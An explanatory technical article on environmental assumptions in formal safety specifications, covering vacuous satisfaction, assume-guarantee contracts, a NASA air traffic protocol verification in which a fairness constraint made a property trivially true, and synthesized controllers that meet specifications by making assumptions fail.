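# Environmental assumptions in safety specifications for autonomous systems

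## Why a system that refuses to serve can count as safe

A safety specification for an autonomous system states what the system must never do. An air traffic controller must never let two aircraft collide, and a driverless car must never hit a pedestrian. Engineers write these statements in logic so that a program can check a design against them or build a design from them. A system that does nothing often satisfies such a specification. For example, an air traffic controller that admits no aircraft has no collisions. To rule out such systems, engineers add requirements to serve. They also add assumptions about the environment, which is everything the system does not control but must respond to, such as arriving aircraft, weather, pilots or other drivers.

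### One runway, one controller

In a simple example, an automatic controller manages a single runway in one-minute steps. At each step it reads an input r, which is true when an aircraft requests the runway, and sets an output g, which is true when the controller clears an aircraft to use it. A cleared aircraft occupies the runway for the two steps after its clearance. The property to protect is that two aircraft are never on the runway at once.

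If every pilot waits for a clearance before entering, two aircraft will be in the same place together only if the system issues clearances at consecutive steps. The property then requires only that the system never do so. The condition on pilots is already an assumption about the environment.

A *trace* is the infinite record of r and g, step by step. Linear temporal logic describes traces with a handful of operators:

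- G p: p holds now and at every later step ("always").
- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q: q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before it ("until").
- p W q: the same, except that q may never come, in which case p holds for ever ("weak until").

The runway property is then G(g → X ¬g), which means that whenever the controller clears an aircraft, it clears nobody at the next step. "Every request eventually gets a clearance" is G(r → F g). GF r, which stacks two operators, means that at every step a request is still to come, so requests arrive infinitely often.

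The two runway formulas belong to different classes, safety and liveness. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both formally and credits the distinction to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, meaning that every trace that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, meaning that every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. No continuation can undo two clearances in a row, so G(g → X ¬g) is a safety property. An aircraft that has waited a thousand steps may still get its clearance at the next one, so G(r → F g) is a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider list "guaranteed service" among their examples of liveness. They also prove that every property is the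 intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, splits the until formula p U q into the liveness part F q and the safety part p W q.

Formally, a service guarantee (a requirement that the system meets requests) is a liveness property if it has no time limit and a safety property if it has one. For example, "cleared at the next step", G(r → X g), is a safety property because one missed step violates it. Lampson (2020), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, makes the same point about a result due within two seconds, and adds that "eventually" is seldom much use to anyone. Wayne, in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, takes a practitioner's view instead. He argues that specifications have implicit timescales, and counts a message that arrives ten days late as a liveness failure.

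In the same passage, Lampson gives the slogan "Code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec." This is too strong under the formal definition, because a controller that clears nobody violates the safety property G(r → X g) one step after the first request. The slogan does hold for prohibitions such as G(g → X ¬g), where the bad thing is an act of the system itself. Many of the properties people have in mind when they call a system safe are also prohibitions.

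### Assumptions and guarantees

*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) divides a specification into assumptions, which set the scope within which the system should behave correctly, and guarantees, which define correct behaviour within that scope. Its example is an arbiter that shares a resource between two processes and may grant access only while an outside signal permits it. The runway example has the same structure if fog can close the runway. Suppose the controller must not clear anyone while the runway is closed, but every request must eventually get a clearance. Because the fog may never lift, this specification is not *realizable*, meaning that no controller can satisfy it under every possible behaviour of the environment. Adding the assumption that the runway is open infinitely often makes it realizable.

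A stronger assumption would also work, but it could make the system unsafe. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives the example of a hardware specification in which a "cancel" signal blocks grants, as fog blocks clearances. Assuming that the signal never comes makes the specification realizable, but a system built on that assumption would ignore the signal. Likewise, a runway controller built on the assumption that the runway never closes could clear aircraft into fog.

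The usual way to join the two parts is an implication:

assumptions → guarantees

An implication from assumptions to guarantees is false only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) set out the four possible outcomes in a table in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*. A trace satisfies the implication if it meets both parts, breaks both, or breaks only the assumptions. Reactive synthesis, which automatically constructs a controller as the winning strategy in a game against the environment, therefore does not rank a controller that serves aircraft above one that makes the assumptions fail.

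### Four ways to pass without a test

A specification is *vacuously satisfied* when it holds for a reason that doesn't test the system. This can happen in four ways in the runway example, each visible in the first six steps of a trace. A dash marks a step where the signal is false.

| What happens | r | g | Specification that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller clears nobody | r – r – r – | – – – – – – | G(g → X ¬g) |
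| The model contains no requests | – – – – – – | – – – – – – | G(r → F g) |
| The controller makes an assumption false | r – – – – – | – – – – – – | (GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g) |
| The assumptions contradict one another | r – r – r – | g g g g g g | (at least six requests in every ten steps ∧ G(r → X ¬r)) → G(g → X ¬g) |

When the controller clears nobody, g is never true, so the rule about what follows a clearance never applies. This is *refusal of service*, which means meeting a safety property by declining, delaying or stopping the activity that the system exists to perform. The remedy is to add a service guarantee such as G(r → F g), which requires that every request is eventually followed by a clearance. The trace in the top row fails this guarantee because the controller never clears the aircraft that asked at step 1.

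The service guarantee also holds trivially in a model without traffic. Any controller satisfies it there, including one that would clear every aircraft as soon as it asked and so put two on the runway if two asked in succession. Separately confirming that the model contains at least one trace with the required traffic rules out this case. Adding an assumption to the implication that requests keep coming does not, because a model without traffic violates the assumption and so makes the implication true. A *fairness constraint*, which discards every trace without infinitely many requests, is also insufficient by itself, because if it discards all the traces, every property holds trivially of the empty set that remains. Tools can automate part of the search for such trivial results.

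The specification in the third row comes from Bloem and colleagues. In runway terms, it assumes that aircraft keep asking for clearance (GF r) and that nobody asks again before a clearance is given. It guarantees that every request gets a clearance at the next step. If the controller never clears anybody, then after the first request either no more requests come, which violates the first assumption, or somebody asks again too early, which violates the second. Because an assumption fails either way, the controller satisfies its specification without serving anybody. Software that builds controllers automatically can arrive at this solution without anyone intending it.

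Contradictory assumptions usually have a more ordinary origin. One engineer takes a demand figure from traffic records and writes "at least six requests in every ten steps". Another takes the spacing rule for approaching aircraft and writes "never two requests in consecutive steps". Ten steps have room for only five spaced requests, so no trace satisfies both assumptions. The implication therefore holds vacuously for every controller, including the one in the bottom row, which clears an aircraft at every step and has two on the runway from step 3 onwards.

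Chatterjee and colleagues propose that the environment must be able to satisfy the assumptions whatever the system does, which excludes both of these last failures. Contradictory assumptions fail this condition. The pair "keep asking, but never twice before a clearance" also fails, because a controller can make it impossible to satisfy by withholding clearances. Bloem and colleagues describe how to check a condition of this kind by running the realizability test with the roles of system and environment swapped, though they call the condition rather strong. It would reject assumptions that any cooperative controller would leave intact. Looking for one trace that satisfies all the assumptions together needs less computation, but catches only contradictions. The specification in the third row would pass this check, because a trace in which requests and clearances alternate satisfies its assumptions.

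### What a traffic floor can do

The assumption that demand does not dry up, a *minimum-demand assumption* or traffic floor, has a different effect depending on who controls the traffic.

Suppose first that aircraft enter the airspace whatever the controller does, as when they cross from a neighboring sector. The safety property is that no two aircraft come closer than a set distance, and the sector has room for at most N aircraft at that distance. If aircraft keep arriving and none leave, the aircraft after the N-th breaks the property. So a controller that maintains the property while aircraft arrive infinitely often must also get infinitely many aircraft out. If at least k arrive in every T minutes, then after m such periods at least km have arrived and at most N remain, so at least km − N have left. (Any aircraft present at the start only raise this number.) The minimum arrival rate and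 the safety property together imply a minimum rate of service, even if the specification doesn't state one, so the controller cannot satisfy the safety property by refusing to serve.

That argument applies to the flow as a whole, not to each aircraft in it. Wayne describes a scheduler that always wakes the task that went to sleep last, so the task that has slept longest may never run. Similarly, a controller that always handled the newest arrival could keep traffic moving through the sector forever while one aircraft circled. An aircraft may also count as having "left" the sector if it was sent somewhere else.

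The floor works differently on the runway because the controller decides who enters. The floor can only be an assumption about requests, since the controller could falsify an assumption that aircraft keep entering by clearing nobody. Aircraft can keep requesting entry without ever being cleared, as the top row of the table shows, so the specification also needs G(r → F g), which requires the controller to eventually grant every request.

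Even that formula lets a single clearance satisfy every earlier request. If three aircraft are waiting and one gets a clearance, the formula requires nothing further for the other two. Each aircraft needs its own request and clearance signals, as each process has in the arbiter of Kress-Gazit and Torfah. They also point out that the guarantees allow unnecessary grants, since an arbiter can satisfy them by granting access to each process in turn without reading the requests. Similarly, a runway controller can satisfy the guarantees by issuing a clearance at every second step, even when no aircraft are waiting.

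### The unbounded floor and the bounded one

The unbounded floor is GF r, which means that requests arrive infinitely often. It is a liveness property, so no finite observation can show that the environment has broken it. It is also very weak, because requests at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfy it even though the runway is idle almost all the time.

The bounded floor requires at least k requests in every T minutes. For k = 1, it can be written compactly in signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic with time limits on its operators. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) uses this logic for networks of controlled systems. The formula F[0,T] r means "a request within T minutes", and putting "always" in front of it gives the floor. For larger k, the specification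 adds a counter of the requests in the last T minutes and requires that it never fall below k once the first T minutes are over. The bounded floor is a safety property. A monitor can count requests and report a breach within T minutes, so this form is more useful for a system in operation.

Assuming that requests keep coming weakens the specification when the assumption stands on the left of the implication. In GF r → (G(g → X ¬g) ∧ G(r → F g)), r is a request for the runway, g is a clearance, and the right side combines the collision rule with the service guarantee. A controller can satisfy this formula by clearing a waiting aircraft only after another has asked behind it. As long as requests keep coming, every aircraft gets a clearance. If they stop, the last aircraft waits forever, but the specification still holds because GF r is false. The controller still cannot put two aircraft on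 the runway, because at any finite step more requests may yet come, and the assumption would then be true with the collision rule already broken.

Putting the bounded floor in place of GF r removes that protection. Once T minutes have passed with fewer than k requests, the assumption is false for the rest of the trace, and the implication permits anything afterwards, including two aircraft on the runway. A quiet hour would release the controller from its most important duty. The sensible course is to keep the collision property outside the implication altogether:

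G(g → X ¬g) ∧ (floor → G(r → F g))

Guaranteeing a deadline, such as clearance within ten minutes, also requires an assumption that demand is not too high. The runway can take one aircraft every two steps. If an aircraft requests clearance at every step, the queue grows by one every two steps, and waiting times eventually exceed any fixed limit.

### Contracts

Different teams build the parts of a large system, and each part belongs to the environment of the others. *Assume-guarantee contracts* apply the same ideas to such systems. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) gives the theory at book length, and *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software tool for computing with contracts, states the definitions briefly. A behaviour is one complete history of all the variables, and a component is the set of behaviours that it allows. A contract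 is a pair (A, Γ), where A is the set of behaviours that meet the assumptions and Γ is the set that meet the guarantees. An environment of the contract is any component whose behaviours all lie in A. An implementation is a component that, combined with any such environment, produces only behaviours in Γ.

One contract *refines* another when it can take the other's place. Its assumptions must be the same or weaker, so that it accepts every environment the other accepts. Its guarantees must be the same or stronger wherever the other's assumptions hold, so that every implementation of it also implements the other. Suppose one runway contract assumes a request at least every hour and guarantees clearance within twenty minutes. A contract that assumes only infinitely many requests and guarantees clearance within ten minutes refines it.

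Adding a traffic floor to a contract shrinks A, which keeps every old implementation and may admit new ones, even though it sounds like a stricter requirement on the controller. At the extreme, A is empty and every component is an implementation. The definition also admits a component that has no behaviour in common with its environment, since an empty set of joint behaviours lies inside any Γ. Both cases appeared in the runway example, and the refinement ordering does not exclude them.

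Contracts between neighbours can also suffer from what Kanno and colleagues call circularity. An approach unit might guarantee to keep handing over aircraft on the assumption that the tower keeps clearing them, while the tower guarantees to keep clearing them on the assumption that approach keeps handing them over. If both stop work, both contracts still hold because each assumption is false. Kanno and colleagues prove that a set of such contracts ensures the intended behaviour of the whole system if and only if each part's guarantee implies what its neighbours assume about it and the graph of possible violations has no cycle. This graph has an arrow from one part to another whenever the first can violate what the second assumes about it. The tower and approach form a cycle, which disappears if approach guarantees its handovers without assuming anything about the tower.

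### When stopping is dangerous

The reasoning so far treats refusal as useless but harmless. This is roughly true for an aircraft at the gate, since the passengers go nowhere but remain unharmed if the tower never clears it. Many machines have a similar *fail-safe state*, such as being stopped or switched off, that they enter when they cannot continue safely.

An aircraft in flight has no such state. Suppose it has forty minutes of fuel when it asks to land. If the controller does nothing, the aircraft comes down anyway. "No aircraft runs out of fuel in the air" is as much a safety property as "never two aircraft on the runway", and it implies a deadline for service. The controller must clear the aircraft to land, or divert it to somewhere within reach, well inside forty minutes. A controller that clears nobody violates this fuel property even though it satisfies the runway property.

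A system can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing if the environment cannot reach the bad state on its own. In that case, only a separate service guarantee rules out inaction. If the environment can reach the bad state while the system stands still, the safety property requires action, provided the specification includes that state. If a specification covers the runway but not fuel, a controller can meet it while aircraft circle overhead and run low on fuel. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that stops serving all planes once more have arrived than its assumptions allow. The system still meets its specification, because the guarantees apply only if the assumptions hold.

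## A NASA air traffic protocol and a property that could not fail

A fairness constraint can hide every failure of a property, even when the engineer had a sensible reason for adding the constraint. This happened in a study of the Automated Airspace Concept, a NASA design for automating much of the work of keeping aircraft apart. Zhao and Rozier (2012), in *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol*, modelled the design before anyone had built it and checked the model against a list of properties. One property was that every alert eventually ends, but the fairness constraint they had chosen made this true of every possible system.

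### Three layers of protection

The concept divides the work according to the time left before a loss of separation, when two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Three programs look for such conflicts and propose manoeuvres, called resolutions, to avoid them: the AutoResolver, the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE) and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS).

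| Program | Time before the predicted conflict | Where it runs | How a resolution reaches the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResolver | 3 to 20 minutes | On the ground | A human controller approves and sends it |
| TSAFE | Under 3 minutes | On the ground | With the controller's approval above one minute, automatically below |
| TCAS | Under 30 seconds | On board each aircraft | Directly, without the ground |

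Between three minutes and one minute before a conflict, the controller can hand it to TSAFE, resolve it manually or wait. When less than one minute remains, TSAFE takes control of the aircraft involved and returns control when the conflict is over. A pilot who receives several resolutions gives priority to TCAS, then TSAFE, then the controller.

Other teams had already examined the three programs separately, but Zhao and Rozier say nobody had verified how the programs work together. They interviewed the system's architects for about 100 person-hours and modelled the design in NuSMV, a *model checker*. A model checker explores every behaviour of a finite model and either confirms that a property holds or returns a counterexample, a trace that violates it.

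The model has 97 Boolean variables. It includes three aircraft, which the designers agreed were enough to cover the meaningful corner cases. A variable for each pair of aircraft records TSAFE's alert status for them as "none", "above" (a conflict more than a minute away) or "below" (less than a minute away). The model leaves out positions and speeds. An alert can begin at any step, and the variable returns to "none" once a pilot has carried out TSAFE's resolution.

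The guarantees depend on four assumptions:

- At least one of the three programs detects every conflict.
- The programs always give correct resolutions, so a conflict ends if the pilot follows the resolution.
- Controllers never give a wrong resolution or omit one that is due, and pilots always respond correctly and in time.
- No hardware fails and no message is lost.

### The constraint that assumed the result

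The property in question is

G(alert ≠ none → F(alert = none))

It requires that whenever there is an alert, a step without one follows. TSAFE alerts are rare, occurring once or twice in an average day, and Zhao and Rozier wanted the model to keep successive alerts apart. They therefore added a fairness constraint that "alert = none" holds infinitely often. Because NuSMV ignores traces that break the constraint, it was in effect checking

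GF(alert = none) → G(alert ≠ none → F(alert = none))

This formula cannot be false. On any trace that satisfies the left side, "alert = none" holds infinitely often, so it holds at some step after any alert, and every alert therefore ends. This is true whatever TSAFE, the controller and the pilots do, so even a design in which TSAFE never sent a resolution would satisfy the formula.

Conversely, if every alert ends, then at every step either there is no alert now or there will be none at some later step, which is what GF(alert = none) means. The constraint and the property are therefore equivalent, so the NuSMV check assumed the property it was meant to prove.

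The mistake is easy to make because the alert variable belongs to the model's environment module, which represents conflicts arising in the airspace. The constraint "There are quiet periods between alerts" therefore looks like a fact about traffic. Traffic determines only when an alert starts, and the system is responsible for resolving the conflict, which ends the alert. The constraint may well be true of a real, working airspace, but only if the system does what the property requires, so it does not belong among the assumptions.

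Some constraint is necessary because the model's steps have no fixed length and the alert variable can keep its value from one step to the next. Without a constraint, the model would include traces in which a conflict stays more than a minute away forever. Zhao and Rozier's revised constraint requires "alert ≠ above" to hold infinitely often, so an alert above the one-minute threshold must eventually end or drop below it.

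The revised constraint allows the property to fail. Consider the trace

none, above, below, below, below, …

in which the alert never ends. The original constraint discards this trace because "none" occurs only once. The revised constraint keeps it because "below" occurs infinitely often, and "below" is different from "above". If the design permits such a trace, NuSMV can now return it.

### How a satisfiability check found the error

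A formula in a specification is certainly a mistake if it is *valid*, meaning true on every trace, or *unsatisfiable*, meaning true on none, because checking it would give the same result for every system. Zhao and Rozier looked for both problems using a *universal model*, which contains every possible trace of the variables. A formula φ is satisfiable exactly when the universal model does not satisfy ¬φ, so an ordinary model checker can run the test. They tested each formula, its negation and, to catch contradictions, all the formulas together.

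The first round found nothing. This is what one would expect, because the alert property taken alone is a reasonable formula, true on some traces and false on others. The problem arises only in combination with the constraint, which NuSMV users declare separately from the specifications. Zhao and Rozier therefore added the fairness constraints to the test. For the alert property, the question becomes whether any trace satisfies

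GF(alert = none) ∧ F(alert ≠ none ∧ G(alert ≠ none))

The left part requires infinitely many steps without an alert, and the right part requires an alert that never ends. No trace satisfies both, so the property has no counterexample and is valid under the constraint.

Each of these tests took less than a minute. Checking all the properties on the full model took more than nine hours on a workstation with 36 gigabytes of memory, and the faulty constraint would then have produced a pass.

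Nine hours is also too long for designers who want to try out changes, so Zhao and Rozier built a second, abstract model in which the variables of the three aircraft take random values at every step. It has all the behaviours of the full model and more, and checking it took about half an hour. Any linear temporal logic property that holds in the abstract model must also hold in the full one. A property that fails has to be checked in the full model, because the failure may come from one of the extra behaviours.

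With the revised constraint, the alert property is false in the abstract model and true in the full one. The aircraft variables in the abstract model are random, so a pilot may never carry out a resolution, and the alert then stays "below" forever. In the full model, pilots always comply. The proof that every alert ends therefore depends on the assumption that pilots are competent. The original constraint would have hidden this dependence by making the property true in both models.

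### Two counterexamples that changed the design

Two other properties failed in the full model, and NASA's designers changed the protocol in response to both.

One of them was that an aircraft handed over to TSAFE should not carry out commands from its previous controller. The first version of the formula was too strict. It counted as a violation any controller's command that a pilot carried out after the handover, including one that a TSAFE resolution would go on to replace, as the design allows. After Zhao and Rozier had narrowed the formula, NuSMV returned a more serious case:

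1. TSAFE detects a conflict between aircraft 1 and 3, less than a minute away. It prepares to take control of both and sends a manoeuvre to aircraft 3 only.
2. Just before TSAFE takes control, the controller sends a command to aircraft 1.
3. The pilot of aircraft 1 has received nothing of higher priority and obeys the controller.

The controller's command doesn't account for the urgent conflict, so it could lead aircraft 1 back into the path of aircraft 3. The pilot doesn't know that control has passed to TSAFE, because the protocol notifies only the controller. The designers added a "hold current route" command that overrides the controller's command for any aircraft in the conflict that doesn't need to manoeuvre.

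The other failed property was that pilots carry out TSAFE's resolutions in the order TSAFE issued them. In the counterexample, TSAFE sends aircraft 1 a manoeuvre to avoid aircraft 3. Before the pilot can carry it out, TCAS raises an alert, which the pilot must follow first. Meanwhile, TSAFE detects a second conflict, between aircraft 1 and 2, and computes a new solution for all three aircraft in which only 2 and 3 manoeuvre. Nobody tells the pilot of aircraft 1 that the earlier manoeuvre is out of date. After responding to TCAS, the pilot flies the old TSAFE resolution because it is next on the list.

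Here the designers added a message that cancels the expired resolution. Zhao and Rozier found that the counterexample also disappears if TSAFE waits to send a new resolution until the aircraft should have finished flying the previous one. This fix needs no extra message, but it delays the response to the second conflict.

In both cases the programs, the controller and the pilots behave as the assumptions require. The fault is in the rules for passing control and replacing instructions, and checking each program separately could not have exposed it.

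### Vacuity detection

Satisfiability checking compares a formula with all conceivable traces and ignores the design. A second technique, *vacuity detection*, examines why a formula holds in one model. Most model checkers return a counterexample when a property fails but nothing to inspect when it holds. Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, argue that a pass also warrants distrust because the model or the specification may contain an error. They take up a method by Beer and colleagues that detects vacuous passes and otherwise produces an *interesting witness*, a trace on which the property holds for the intended reason.

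The method replaces one part of the formula with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy, and checks the model again. If the harder formula also holds, the replaced part had no influence on the result, and the original pass was vacuous. If the harder formula fails, its counterexample is the interesting witness. Like every trace of the model, it satisfies the original formula, but only because of the replaced part.

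The runway's service guarantee, G(r → F g), has two parts to test. Replacing g with "false" gives G(r → F false). Since "false" never becomes true, this can hold only if there are no requests, so it simplifies to G ¬r. Replacing r with "true" gives GF g, which means clearances come infinitely often whether or not there are requests. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* (Barnat, Bauch and colleagues, 2015) gives the same two formulas as the standard signs of a vacuous pass for a request and its response.

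In a runway model without requests, G(r → F g) and G ¬r both hold, so the check reports that the clearance part of the formula made no difference. If the model contains requests, G ¬r fails, and the model checker returns a trace with a request in it. A clearance must follow that request because the original property holds throughout the model, so the engineer can see the controller serve an aircraft in the trace.

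Testing the request part is less informative. A controller that clears an aircraft at every second step satisfies GF g, and the check correctly reports that requests do not affect clearances. But if the model includes the traffic floor GF r as a fairness constraint, requests never stop. Each request leads to a clearance, so GF g holds for every controller that meets the service guarantee, including one that clears aircraft only on request. The check then reports a vacuous pass although nothing is wrong.

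Such false alarms are a known drawback. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which the people verifying a system did not consider every detected vacuity a problem. They add that some definitions of vacuity need computationally demanding algorithms, so a user can wait a long time for a result of no interest. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe the method of Beer and colleagues as efficient but limited to a restricted set of properties. They say Kupferman and Vardi's method covers more properties and examines formulas in finer detail, but criticize Kupferman and Vardi for leaving open whether the finer examination is practical and useful.

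### What each check finds and misses

Vacuity detection would have been a poor guide to the error in the NASA study, because its tests give the same results for the empty proof and the real one. Replacing the first part of the alert property with "true" gives GF(alert = none), which is equivalent to the property itself. It therefore holds whenever the property does, and the check raises a warning under both the faulty constraint and the revised one. Replacing the second part with "false" gives the claim that no alert ever occurs. This fails under both constraints, and the interesting witness is a trace in which an alert begins and ends, as it should. The warning could still have helped an attentive engineer, because the simplified formula is identical to the fairness constraint.

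The two techniques cover different errors:

| Error | Satisfiability check with fairness constraints | Vacuity detection |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint implies the property | Found | Alarm, but the same alarm after the repair |
| The model contains no requests | Missed | Found |
| No trace of the model meets the constraint | Missed | Found, since every harder formula also holds |
| The constraint hides some counterexamples and leaves others | Missed | Missed |
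| An assumption is false in the real airspace | Missed | Missed |

The fourth row applies even to the revised NASA constraint, which still discards every trace in which an alert stays above one minute forever. Zhao and Rozier can defend this because in reality the time to a conflict decreases, but that defence relies on knowledge of air traffic, which neither check provides.

The last row matters more for safety. Both checks use only formulas, constraints and models that people have written, with no observations of aircraft. Passing them doesn't show whether a busy controller might send a wrong command, whether a fourth aircraft would create a new kind of conflict, or how often a data link drops a message. Dropped messages matter directly for the two repairs, because the designers fixed both counterexamples by adding messages. If the "hold current route" command is lost, the pilot of aircraft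 1 is again following a controller who is no longer in charge. Zhao and Rozier planned to include component failure rates in a later, probabilistic model.

### Checking requirements before there is a model

Engineers usually write requirements long before they have a model to test them on. Barnat and colleagues, working with the aerospace company Honeywell, adapted these checks to that stage. In one of their examples, the first requirement is that a signal stays on once it has come on, and the second is that the signal is never on for two steps in a row. A consistency check accepts the pair, because a system in which the signal never comes on satisfies both. Barnat and colleagues therefore also require the system to have at least one behaviour that satisfies each requirement for a substantive reason, which here means a behaviour in which the signal comes on. With this condition added, the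 tool reports that the requirements are inconsistent.

The tool also searches for the smallest groups of requirements that contradict one another. To save work, it skips any group that contains a known contradiction and any group that lies inside a known consistent one. Another example has three requirements for cabin heating. First, passengers may always ask for more heat, and the heater eventually responds to every request. Second, the heater has a finite amount of fuel. Third, an override command ends all requests. The search finds that the first requirement conflicts with each of the other two.

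These conflicts depend on how Barnat and colleagues translated the first sentence, "A request may always be issued." They wrote it as the requirement GF a, which means that requests must keep occurring forever, with no limit on the time between them. If requests were merely allowed, they could stop after the override or before the fuel ran out, and all three requirements could hold.

Translation errors of this kind are common. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) analysed 87 specifications from a study in which 30 people used a graphical tool to formalize statements about cars. Twenty of them had little or no experience with requirements, and the other ten came from industry and had some. Nineteen of the specifications failed a check that needs no model of the car: five were valid or unsatisfiable,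 nine contained a redundant condition, and five more had a part that made no difference.

One statement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds the speed goes above 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. In a separate survey, a respondent with a background in formal logic wrote it as

F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20] v > 100)

where v is the speed and the brackets give time limits in seconds. The formula is true of every car. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its left side is false. If there is no such moment, the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, so the implication is true at the start. The respondent needed "and" where the formula has "if … then".

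### Counting the tests that test something

For many physical systems, such as cars, no model checker can explore every behaviour, so engineers simulate them on a large number of inputs. Dokhanchi and colleagues apply the idea of vacuity to individual test runs, calling a run vacuous if the situation that a requirement governs never occurs in it.

They applied this definition to a simulated automatic transmission, using a program that searches for inputs that violate a requirement. One requirement was that the transmission never shifts from second gear to first and back to second within 2.5 seconds. Of 2,000 runs, 1,989 contained no shift from second to first in the period the requirement covers, so only 11 tested it. For a similar requirement about shifting into first gear, 1,994 of 2,000 runs were vacuous. For a third, which limits the car's speed as long as the engine speed stays low,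 97 of 307 runs were vacuous.

Vacuity detection in a model checker would not have revealed these proportions, because a property passes the check if even one trace contains the relevant gear change. The difference between model checking and simulation matters most for rare events. A model checker covers TSAFE alerts however rarely they occur, whereas a simulation that replays an average day of traffic would test alert handling only once or twice.

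## Automatically built controllers that suppress the demand they should serve

A service guarantee usually depends on an assumption about demand, and some controllers can make that assumption false. In the NASA study, engineers wrote the faulty constraint by hand. In reactive synthesis, a program searches for a controller that satisfies the specification, and it may find one that does so by preventing the environment from meeting the specification's assumptions. A short specification from Bloem and colleagues, listed earlier among the vacuous passes on the runway, is an example.

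### A controller that grants nothing

The specification is

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

where r is a request and g is a grant. GF r is the recurrence assumption, and G(r → X(¬r W g)) is the no-repeat assumption, which forbids a second request before a grant.

Suppose an idle controller keeps g false at every step.

1. If the environment never makes a request, the recurrence assumption is false.
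2. If it makes its first request at step 1, the guarantee requires a grant at step 2. The controller gives none, so the guarantee is now broken for good.
3. From step 2 onwards, the no-repeat assumption forbids another request until a grant comes. Since no grant ever comes, it forbids requests forever.
4. If the environment obeys, there is only one request in the whole trace, and the recurrence assumption is false.
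5. If the environment asks again, say at step 5, the no-repeat assumption is false.

One of the assumptions fails in every case, so the implication is true on every trace. A controller that grants each request one step later also satisfies the specification, but the formula doesn't favour it. The idle controller is simpler, since its output never changes and it needs no memory. Bloem and colleagues mention that a synthesis program that minimizes circuit size may exploit this kind of freedom.

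In this small example, deleting both assumptions would solve the problem, because a controller can always grant a request one step later. This seldom works in practice because, as Bloem and colleagues point out, engineers typically add assumptions only when they need them, so usually no controller exists without the assumptions.

### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis treats the specification as the rules of a game between the controller and the environment. At each step the environment chooses the inputs and the controller chooses the outputs. The game never ends, and the controller wins if the resulting trace of inputs and outputs satisfies the specification. A strategy is a rule that gives the next output for every possible history, and a winning strategy wins whatever the environment does. For specifications in linear temporal logic, a winning strategy needs only finite memory, so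 a program can turn it into a circuit or code.

To find such a strategy, the program translates the formula into a graph whose vertices record the part of the history that still matters, such as whether a request is waiting. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the translation as two steps, each of which can enlarge the result exponentially, and no method avoids this growth in the worst case.

Because the specification is an implication, the controller can satisfy it by meeting the guarantees or by making the assumptions fail. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, then injures one in the last few minutes.

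### GR(1) and a stricter implication

Many synthesis tools accept only a restricted class of specifications called *GR(1)*, short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Its core is the formula

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF b₁ ∧ … ∧ GF bₙ)

in which each a is a condition that the environment must bring about infinitely often and each b is one that the controller must bring about infinitely often. Safety assumptions and safety guarantees limit the moves that each player may make. The guarantee "every request eventually gets a grant" fits this pattern. If w means that a request is waiting, the guarantee becomes GF ¬w. A program can solve a GR(1) game in time that grows with the square of the number of states, which makes the class practical.

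GR(1) synthesis also uses a stricter reading of the implication, in which the controller must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The controller is not allowed to break a safety guarantee now, even if it can force the environment to break an assumption later.

This repairs the specification above, which is Example 1 in the paper by Bloem and colleagues. "A grant at the next step" is a safety guarantee, and the idle controller violates it at step 2. If the environment then stays silent, the environment violates no safety assumption. Permanent silence would violate GF r, but that is a liveness assumption, which no finite trace can violate. The idle controller therefore fails the repaired specification, and the program has to find a controller that issues grants.

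Example 3 in the same paper changes only the guarantee, from a grant at the next step to a grant eventually:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → F g)

The guarantee is now a liveness property, so the idle controller does not violate it at any finite step. The environment must again either never send a request or send one too early, so the idle controller wins even under the stricter reading.

A deadline turns the guarantee back into a safety property, but this helps only if the deadline is short enough. Suppose the controller must grant each request within ten steps, and the specification assumes at least one request in every five steps. After a request at step 1, the idle controller forces the environment to break one of its assumptions by step 6. The grant is not overdue until step 11, and by then the stricter reading no longer binds the controller. If grants are instead due within five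 steps and the specification assumes a request only every ten, the grant is overdue at step 6, while the environment can go without sending another request until step 11 before it breaks an assumption. The idle controller then violates the specification.

### Conditions on controllers and on assumptions

Bloem and colleagues report two definitions by D'Ippolito, Braberman, Piterman and Uchitel (2013) that exclude the idle controller directly:

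- An *assumption-preserving* controller never prevents the environment from meeting its assumptions.
- A *best-effort* controller may prevent it, but only where this is unavoidable. If the controller has made the assumptions impossible to meet after some finite trace, then no other controller that achieves the guarantees could have left them possible after that trace.

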